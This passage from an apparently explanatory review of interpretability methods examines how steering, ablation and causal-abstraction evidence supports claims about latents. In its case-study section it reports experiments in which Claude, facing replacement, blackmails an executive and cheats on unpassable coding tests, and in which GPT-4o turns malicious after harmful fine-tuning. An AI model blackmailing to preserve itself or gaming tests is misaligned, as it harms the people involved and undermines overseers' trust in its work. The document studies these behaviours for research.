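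So the later layers do respond to these added directions, and the classifiers mostly don't detect the effects. This supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's title, but it still matters for causal claims. A researcher who checks a steering vector only by scoring the intended trait can't distinguish it from many other vectors, which may differ from it in everything she didn't score.

### Side effects on other concepts

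Mueller and colleagues measured some of those other effects. They generated sentences from a grammar with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment, and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training sentences.

By the usual measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Mueller and colleagues then chose the latent with the highest gradient attribution for each concept value and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. They measured the effect on each concept with probes on the model's last layer.

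Steering moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also changed other concepts. Mueller and colleagues define a latent's selectivity as its effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of the other concepts. For most SAEs, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.3, the unintended effects add up to more than three times the intended one, spread over seven to nine other values. A few latents had selectivity above 1.

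For the standard SAE on Pythia, average selectivity was 0.30 whether the correlation between concepts in the training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation wasn't the main cause of the side effects. The language models themselves may have learned that the concepts go together, because scientific writing, for instance, often uses the passive voice. Setting a latent to five times its maximum could also add side effects, because it takes the activation well outside its natural range.

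Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues infer that the latents act on separate subspaces. Additivity does not establish this, because any two edits have additive effects if the output responds linearly, even when both use the same direction. Additivity is still useful, because a researcher who has measured the side effects of each latent can predict those of a combination. It is unknown how far this extends beyond the four concepts and the simple grammar tested.

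### One edit, different effects on different prompts

Ablating an SAE latent always moves the activation along the same line, and only the distance varies with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues asked whether the output also moves in a consistent direction. They ablated the same latent on up to 64 prompts, recorded how all the logits changed on each, and compared the directions of the changes. They used three kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

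Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on what a latent does. Some latents help the model recall a fact, such as the country a city is in. Others help it carry out an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. For factual recall, 10,632 latents were active on enough prompts to analyze, and only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few dimensions. Among 239 latents selected for copying, rule-following and translation tasks, 3 had a consistent direction, and most of the rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns they tested for. These counts depend on the chosen thresholds and come from a single layer of one model.

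Latents whose effects have no consistent direction can still matter a great deal. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of words and the model has to give the right label. Ablating nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. None of the first nine had a consistent effect on the logits. This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, since removing it should lower the logit of "apple" on one prompt and of "car" on another. Its effect may be consistent on the log-probability of the correct word but inconsistent on the logit of any fixed word. A claim about the effect of setting a latent to a value therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the edit.

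## From a measured effect to a claim about the mechanism

Suppose a researcher has specified both the edit and the outcome, and finds that ablating a harmfulness latent makes refusals less common. Using refusals as their example, Joshi and colleagues explain that such a result supports the claim that editing this layer changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not the claim that the researcher has found "the" refusal mechanism. The stronger claim attributes several properties to the latent, which can have some of them without the others.

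| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Giving the latent the value it has during the behavior is enough to produce the behavior. | Patch that value into runs without the behavior. |
| Necessity | The behavior doesn't occur without the latent. | Ablate the latent in runs with the behavior. |
| Mediation | A change in the prompt affects the behavior by changing the latent. | Change only the latent, or change the prompt and hold the latent fixed. |
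| Uniqueness | No other latent, circuit or algorithm passes the same tests. | Search for others that do. |

This kind of sufficiency is much weaker than requiring the latents to be a sufficient summary of H, which would rule out every other influence on the output.

### A network with two paths

Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A toy network copies x into two latents, a and b, and refuses (F = 1) if either of them is 1, so F = max(a, b).

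On a harmful request, both latents are 1. Ablating a leaves F = max(0, 1) = 1, so the network still refuses. Ablating b also changes nothing, but ablating both stops the refusal. On a harmless request, setting either latent to 1 produces a refusal. Each latent is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although the network needs at least one of them to refuse. A researcher who ablates latents one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Gradients taken on harmful requests can mislead her in the same way, because if the network computes F as min(1, a + b), the slope at a = b = 1 is zero.

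Real models show the same pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites the "hydra effect" discovered by McGrath and colleagues, in which ablating a component that seemed important does not change the behavior because other pathways are enough to produce it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

A backup path can also stay inactive until the main one is removed. Suppose b is 1 only if the request is harmful and a is 0. On an ordinary harmful request, a is 1 and b is 0, so a alone produces the refusal. Ablating a sets b to 1, and the network still refuses. To tell this network from the original one, the researcher can ablate a while holding b at its value from the unedited run. The refusal then disappears in the backup network, which shows that a was producing it, but remains in the original network, where b was already 1. This test requires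 knowing where the backup is.

### How much of an effect passes through a latent

Mediation is a matter of degree. Write F(x, a) for the output on prompt x with the latent set to a, and a(x) for the value that x normally gives the latent. If the prompt changes from x to x′, the total effect is F(x′, a(x′)) − F(x, a(x)). Two other comparisons separate the paths:

$$\text{indirect effect} = F(x, a(x')) - F(x, a(x))$$

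$$\text{direct effect} = F(x', a(x)) - F(x, a(x))$$

The indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays the same but the latent takes the value it would have under the new prompt. The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the latent keeps its old value. In medicine, nobody can observe the outcome needed to calculate the indirect effect, because that would require an untreated patient whose body responds at one point as if treated. In a network, an ordinary patch produces this outcome, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

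We can divide the total effect among the latents only if their contributions add up. The table compares three networks in which a and b both equal x. "Patching" puts the harmful value of a into a harmless run and records how much the output rises. "Resetting" puts the harmless value of a into a harmful run and records how much the output falls.

| Output | Total effect | Patching a | Resetting a |
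|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three networks give the same output on every natural prompt. In the max network, patching attributes the whole effect to a and also to b, so the shares add up to twice the total. In the min network, which refuses only if both latents are 1, patching attributes none of the effect to either latent.

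We can write any function of two binary latents as

$$F = F_0 + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$$

Patching a gives an effect of α, while resetting it gives α + γ. The interaction γ is −1 for max and 1 for min. It contributes only when both latents change, so it doesn't belong to either one, and more prompts or more careful patching won't settle how to divide it. Reporting both figures is more informative than averaging them, because the average is 0.5 in every row, whether the latent is redundant or indispensable.

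### Testing a whole algorithm

A claim about a mechanism usually involves several variables and the order in which the model computes them. Causal abstraction tests the whole claim by checking whether the network responds to interventions the way the proposed algorithm does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for interpretability.

Geiger and colleagues use a task from psychology as an example. A participant sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A small network, simplified from one of theirs, solves the task for four objects, x₁ to x₄, each coded as 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units: max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. The output is |p − q|, which is 0 when the pairs show the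 same relation.

1. The researcher writes down a high-level causal model. Here, B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.
2. She chooses an alignment, which specifies where the network represents each variable and how to translate its values. B₁ corresponds to the first two units and means "match" when both are zero. B₂ corresponds to the last two in the same way.
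3. She picks a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1), and a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The high-level model answers no for the base input. She reruns it with B₁ set to its value from the source input. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes yes.
4. She makes the corresponding change in the network, which is called an interchange intervention. Patching the first two units from the source input changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Then p and q are both 1, and the output is 0, which also means yes.
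5. She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The share of cases in which the two answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This network scores 100%. Lower scores should be compared with a baseline, because the answer shouldn't change when the base and source inputs have the same value of B₁. If that happens half the time, a patch that does nothing will score 50%.

The alignment matters as much as the score. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each high-level variable.

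Trained networks rarely represent each variable in its own set of neurons, so distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, looks for variables along rotated directions. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k, and starts from an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies the first k entries from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the later layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network, to make the output match the high-level model's answer as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, no alignment with sets of neurons worked but a rotation did.

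The search is trained on the answers it is meant to test, so its accuracy is evidence only when measured on new pairs of inputs. Even then, what the accuracy shows depends on how flexible the alignment map is.

### When the alignment map can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

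- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always have different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own and leave at least one free in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

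The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For an algorithm with one variable, the idea is as follows.

1. Each input has its own activation, so the activation determines the input and therefore the variable's value. The map puts this value in one coordinate and uses the others to identify the input.
2. An interchange intervention replaces the variable's coordinate with its value from the source input. If the two values differ, no natural input has the resulting combination of coordinates.
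3. The map can translate this combination back into any unused activation. It uses one from which the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts, and the assumption about outputs guarantees that one exists.

The perfect match comes from the map, not from how the network works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

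In experiments on the matching task, rotations gave a much worse match in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stores its variables. With a trained nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most flexible maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

One proposed algorithm, which stores the first object in its variable, could not be matched this way. No map scored much above 50% for it. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million pairs to 1,000, the nonlinear map scored over 99% on those 1,000 pairs. They suggest that the map had enough capacity to fit a few cases but not the complicated function that the theorem requires.

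They then tested Pythia language models on the task of naming who receives an object, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. With rotations, the quality of the match followed the model's actual performance much more closely. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the results on untrained models.

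### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along directions. The theorem then no longer applies, but the conclusion depends on a hypothesis that the test can't check. The restriction can also miss variables that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store the symbols nonlinearly.

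Linear maps don't completely solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a map can combine a direction that distinguishes prompts with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Suppose the first entry of an activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model uses only the second entry to choose the verb, writing "are" if it is above 0 and "is" otherwise. "The man" has the activation (−1, −1), and "the woman" has (1, −1).

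With a rotation, a patch along one direction measures the difference between two prompts and makes the change along that same direction. Patching "the woman" into "the man" along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 0), which is just short of changing the verb. A general linear map can measure along one direction and make the change along another. If it measures the first entry and makes the change along (1, 1), patching the same prompts gives (1, 1), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender now seems to control the verb's number, though it doesn't in English or in the model. Unlike in the patching illusion, where the direction that moved the output was dormant on natural prompts, the direction here is one the model uses every time it chooses a verb.

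Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. That result is harmless in itself, because nobody would propose that algorithm. Their other example is more worrying. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable that records whether to carry a one. Patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone didn't produce a good match, but the slightly more flexible map did.

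The researchers then moved prompts around the two-dimensional plane they had found with the map. One diagonal separated prompts with a carry from those without, but moving prompts along the other diagonal changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the prompts also changed the output. The researchers could also use the carry information to change sums by amounts other than ten, which no rule for carrying would do.

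Removing the plane left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The plane is therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for addition. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the plane, since a latent can be in use and still be unnecessary, as in the two-path network, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for ablations. The separate diagonals are better evidence, because redundancy wouldn't explain them.

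### Requiring the match to generalize

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behavior, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does in cases not used to find the map. For example, a child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also solve it with shapes and arrows.

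An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this requirement. In their main tests on language models, the training and test sentences shared many names. When they tested the maps on new names, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still matched the trained model perfectly. A rotation also did reasonably well on the trained model. The nonlinear map's earlier match with the untrained model had probably depended on the particular names, while in the trained model it had found something more general.

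Generalization to similar cases isn't enough to support a claim about the mechanism. The map that linked gender to number also worked on held-out sentences, because the directions it joined were present in those sentences too. A stricter test would change something that shouldn't matter if the model uses the proposed algorithm. If a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, for instance, it shouldn't matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues, who found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

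### Many valid explanations

There may be many matches, even if each is genuine. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the possible explanations for networks small enough to allow it. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

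Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

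These networks are tiny, and nobody can run the same count on a language model. The criterion for a circuit is also lenient, because it requires a circuit to be sufficient for the behavior but not necessary. In the max network, a alone, b alone and the two together all reproduce the behavior when we delete the rest, so there are three valid circuits. This correctly shows that either path can produce a refusal. But "the network refuses through a" is false if it means that a is the only path, because ablating a in the full network doesn't stop refusals.

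A causal claim about a specified edit doesn't require a unique explanation, just as it doesn't require unique latents. The claim that a is "the" mechanism in the max network is false, because b can also produce a refusal. A claim about which algorithm the network uses remains undecided as long as rival algorithms pass the same tests.

Undecided claims matter most when the competing explanations make different predictions about something nobody has tested. Méloux and colleagues warn that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make very different predictions about new data. A researcher with access to the network can look for an edit or a prompt for which two explanations predict different results, and then test it. Some explanations may predict the same result for every possible test. Méloux and colleagues compare this case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of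 classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer would lose little by using whichever explanation is more convenient, but couldn't claim that the network uses one and not the other.

### Controlling a behavior and computing it

A direction *controls* a behavior if moving activations along it changes the behavior. A model *uses* a variable to compute the behavior if, on natural prompts, the input affects the output through that variable. Control is evidence of use, but the gender example has the first without the second. Patching and ablation together can still fail to distinguish them:

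| Latent | Patching it in produces the behavior | Ablating it stops the behavior | Changing only what separates the prompts changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One of two parallel paths | Yes | No | Yes |
| A parasite feature | Yes | No | No |

A redundant path and a parasite feature give the same results in the first two tests but differ in the last column. In the max network, a separates harmful from harmless requests, and changing a alone in a harmless run produces a refusal. In the gender example, changing only the first entry turns (−1, −1) into (1, −1), and the model still writes "is". In a real model, the researcher has to find the direction that separates the prompts, and there may be several.

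Drawing on philosophical work on representation, Geiger and colleagues add that a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last condition suggests testing a latent on the model's mistakes. If a model refuses a harmless question about killing a computer process, a latent it uses to judge harmfulness should often be high. If the latent is low, either the mistake arose elsewhere or the model doesn't rely on that latent to decide whether to refuse.

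## How published causal claims have been tested and reported

Three recent studies show how researchers support causal claims about latents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports a search for latents that make a model malicious. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes steering a chatbot along directions for emotions such as desperation. In particle physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) examines which latents a model uses to interpret detector data.

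| | Persona latents | Emotion vectors | Neutrino latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PolarBERT |
| Candidates | 2.1 million SAE latents | 171 emotion words | 1,024 SAE latents |
| Basis for selection | Rise in activity after harmful training | Average activations over stories | Ability to separate kinds of events |
| Edit | Steering | Steering | Removing or overwriting latents |
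| Outcome | Malicious answers | Preferences, blackmail, cheating | Predicted direction and predicted error |

### A persona behind misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after further training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and claimed that "misaligned persona" latents control it.

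To find these latents, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most. They steered the original model along each one at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they chose the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and ended up with ten latents. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

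The limit on incoherence makes it unlikely that the edits just broke the model. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did lead to errors. Wang and colleagues interpreted the latents after steering, so their expectations about personas didn't determine which latents they tested.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses the method but changes this order. It ranks 200 latents per subject by how much their activity rises, then selects by hand, favoring latents whose descriptions mention toxic content, sarcasm, or prompts that get around safety training. This saves work, but latents with unexpected descriptions are less likely to reach the steering stage, so if the remaining latents mostly concern personas, that is partly a result of the selection.

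Wang and colleagues also describe the toxic persona latent as mediating misalignment, which is a stronger claim than saying that steering it controls misalignment. Suppose the misalignment score is the sum of two latents, a and b, and harmful training raises a from 0 to 0.5 and b from 0 to 4. Steering a down by 4.5 brings the score to zero, but returning a to its value before training only lowers the score from 4.5 to 4, because most of the effect of training passes through b. Steering away from a latent can therefore suppress a behavior that the latent did little to produce. Wang and colleagues call their account of personas a plausible explanation and say their understanding of how the latents relate to behavior is limited. The steering results don't support a stronger conclusion.

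### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues claim that representations of emotion concepts causally influence Claude's behavior, and stress that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. To find a direction for each emotion, they had Claude write stories in which a character feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over the stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Since every emotion had the same number of stories per topic, topic is unlikely to explain the differences between the directions. Style and plot still might, and the researchers acknowledge that some confounding probably remains.

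In the first steering experiment, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and its choices were converted into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction on the words describing half of the activities raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's score had predicted preferences without steering.

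All 35 edits had the same strength, so a general disturbance can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. But the emotion directions overlap. Their largest shared component runs from fear to joy, and a single direction for pleasantness could produce much of the correlation. The experiment is good evidence that pleasantness affects Claude's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that 35 separate emotions do.

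Pleasantness doesn't explain the result of a test scenario in which Claude, working as a company's email assistant, learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

| Steering (strength 0.05) | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

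Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering toward desperation also increased cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as Sofroniew and colleagues raised the steering strength from −0.1 to 0.1.

Strong steering toward "angry" lowered the blackmail rate because Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. A researcher who recorded only blackmail would have counted this as an improvement. Steering toward "calm" made Claude more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, so using it to prevent blackmail would create a different problem.

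There is less evidence that desperation contributes to blackmail without steering. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with fifty runs each, the "desperate" score tended to be higher on versions that led to more blackmail. This makes such a contribution more plausible, but the six prompts could differ in many other ways. Mediation could be tested by running a high-pressure version while holding the score at its value from a milder one. Sofroniew and colleagues expect many other representations to be involved, and don't claim that desperation is the whole mechanism.

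### One latent, two verdicts

IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light from particle collisions. PolarBERT condenses the light pulses from each event into 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses them to predict where the neutrino came from. The head receives no other input, so no information can bypass an edit to these numbers, whereas language models rarely have a place to intervene where this is true.

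Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues required each SAE latent to pass three tests.

1. **Association.** The latent must distinguish one kind of event from another. They measured this by the chance that it is higher on a random event of the right kind than on one of the other kind, with a threshold of 0.75.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still do so among events with similar pulse counts, total light and direction.
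3. **Causal relevance.** Removing it must change the output by more than a fixed minimum, and by at least two standard deviations more than removing latents that fire equally often. They used 20 such control latents.

The researchers set the thresholds in advance and used separate sets of events to find, confirm and edit latents. The best latent responded to bright, low-noise events. It scored 0.91 for association and 0.79 after matching. For another latent, low-noise events were 15 times as common among its highest activations as in the whole sample, but it scored 0.51 after matching, barely better than guessing.

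Removing the bright-event latent raised the direction head's error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls. Removing it together with 193 related latents also made no difference. For scale, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction head's error. This time, removing the bright-event latent raised the predicted error, measured as one plus the error in degrees, by about 36%. Both results held in all four SAEs, each trained with a different random seed. The second result shows that the removal procedure can detect an effect when there is one, which makes the first result more convincing. It also shows that a causal claim about a latent needs to specify the output, because the same latent in the same layer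 matters to only one of the two heads.

One latent failed the selectivity test but still had a large effect. Its average activation rises with brightness, and removing it increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright, low-noise events. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, so the direction head evidently depends on the latent staying near its usual value and doesn't use a higher value as a sign of a brighter event. The ablation result alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the head relies on brightness.

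### Choosing a fair comparison

Adding a large vector to a model's activations may change its behavior whatever the vector's direction. Researchers therefore often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, called norm-matched controls. If the random vectors work just as well, the effect can't be attributed to the steering vector's particular direction.

Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, though. Natural activations can vary mostly within a small part of the space, such as the roughly 60 of 4,096 dimensions that Venkatesh and Kurapath measured in Llama. A random direction has, on average, only 60/4,096, or 1.5%, of its squared length in that part. If the later layers respond mainly to those 60 dimensions, almost any direction computed from real activations will beat a random one, whatever concept it represents.

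Better controls resemble the latent under study in everything except the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues' other emotion vectors partly serve this purpose, as do the latents with matched firing rates in the neutrino study. In that study, removing a control set of 194 latents typically raised the direction error by more than 7 degrees. If removing the 194 bright-event latents had raised it by 5 degrees, the increase would have seemed large without the controls, but it would not have been evidence that those latents mattered more than the control latents.

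The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. Even a latent with no special effect has a 1 in 21 chance of showing a larger effect than all 20 comparable controls. That may be acceptable for a single latent chosen in advance, but a search through hundreds would produce many false discoveries.

### Testing the winner of a search

Suppose none of 1,000 latents has any effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The ten latents with the highest measurements will appear to raise misalignment by 2.7 points on average. If those ten were measured again on new prompts, their average effect would be close to zero.

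Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank latents, select among them and measure their effects, so the reported effects are probably somewhat too large. This reuse is unlikely to explain the effects entirely, because the ten latents also suppressed misalignment in separately retrained models. When the search used the training data instead of the 44 prompts, it still ranked the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents among its top 100.

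The same problem arises when a researcher tries one direction, looks at the result, and then adjusts the layer or the strength. Each choice depends on earlier data, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that she chose the edit before seeing any. She could correct for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, an effect would have to be about four standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of two. But it's hard to count the tests she would have run if earlier results had been different.

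A simpler approach is to fix the edit, the outcome and the threshold, then test them once on prompts not used in the search. The interval is then valid however the researcher found the edit. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues reserved 2% of their million events for this. New prompts are also easy to get for a language model, whereas a medical researcher would have to recruit new patients. Rerunning the old prompts isn't a substitute, because it averages out the randomness in the model's word choices but not the peculiarities of those prompts.

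### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions shown. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result by running a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with the sentences' sentiment, and a probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

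Multiple testing could explain some of the correlations, but probably not the probe's success. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the activations for "terrible" and "wonderful" differ, and a probe can learn which vectors go with positive reviews. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent it.

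SAEs have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues got high-scoring descriptions from a random GPT-2. A plausible description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that training produced the latent.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network's result is clearly different. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call the test "a very low bar", and it doesn't suit every claim. For example, an untrained Claude isn't capable of blackmail, so comparing it with the trained model would provide little evidence about whether desperation causes blackmail. Random weights are a useful baseline for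 claims about what a network has learned to represent, but claims about what an edit does need controls from the trained network.

An earlier stage of training can also serve as a baseline. A linear probe explained 99.7% of the variance in events' total light before PolarBERT learned to predict directions, and 96.0% afterwards. The first stage of training had required the model to predict total light, so finding it in the activations is not evidence that the direction head depends on it.

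### Two audits of the literature

To examine how often published claims go beyond their evidence, Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had one, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five used a measure of success, such as the effect of an ablation, to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. One person classified all the papers, which were not a random sample.

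Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Lin and Liu again reported finding no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section, so this result adds almost no evidence. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a measure of success for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement shows how unclear the papers are, but the coding categories may be unclear too.

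The pilot study by Joshi and colleagues covered 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each method and each claim on Pearl's ladder of causation, and counted a gap when the claim was on a higher rung than the method. They found a gap in 53.5% of the claims they could score (95% interval: 44% to 63%). The rate was practically the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

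A language model did the original coding, and seven models, including that one, repeated it with moderate agreement (0.56 on a similar scale). Human involvement was limited but included checking 43 of the claims against the papers. The result also depends on how one interprets ordinary words. The scheme treats "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, even if the authors meant only "can be decoded from" and "the circuit we found". For 12 claims, the gap came only from such conventions. When Joshi and colleagues counted those claims as having no gap, the rate fell to 47%. They warn against using the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

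Both audits identify a real habit of wording, which also appears in the studies of personas and emotions. The steering experiments in those two studies support the words "control" and "influence", but both papers also use forms of "mediate", which requires evidence about the path by which natural prompts affect behavior.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
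2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails.

For the persona study, one assumption might be that harmful training works mainly by raising the toxic persona latent. Returning the latent to its earlier value in the retrained model would test this. If misalignment persisted, the claim about mediation would fail, but the claim about control would be unaffected. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The fourth requirement is the best protection against this, because authors must report a result and not just a list.

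### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability should aim for this kind of rigor. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would mean progress toward a final goal, and judge methods by the resulting behavior. On this view, measures such as reconstruction error or the quality of a latent's description matter much less.

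The case studies provide considerable support for this view. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed one model's misalignment by training it on 120 examples of secure code, which required no claim about latents. Their toxic persona latent also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment, so it can provide a useful warning whether or not it mediates anything. In the neutrino study, keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduced the median error from 51 degrees to 3.2, and a simple linear predictor did as well as the second head. The bright-event latent had passed every test but was a poor way to select events because it is active on only about 14% of them.

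Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real one. To justify expecting this, the evidence has to rule out explanations of the success that would not hold on the real task, a requirement they call identifiability. They cite SAE probes that fail when the data change and model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

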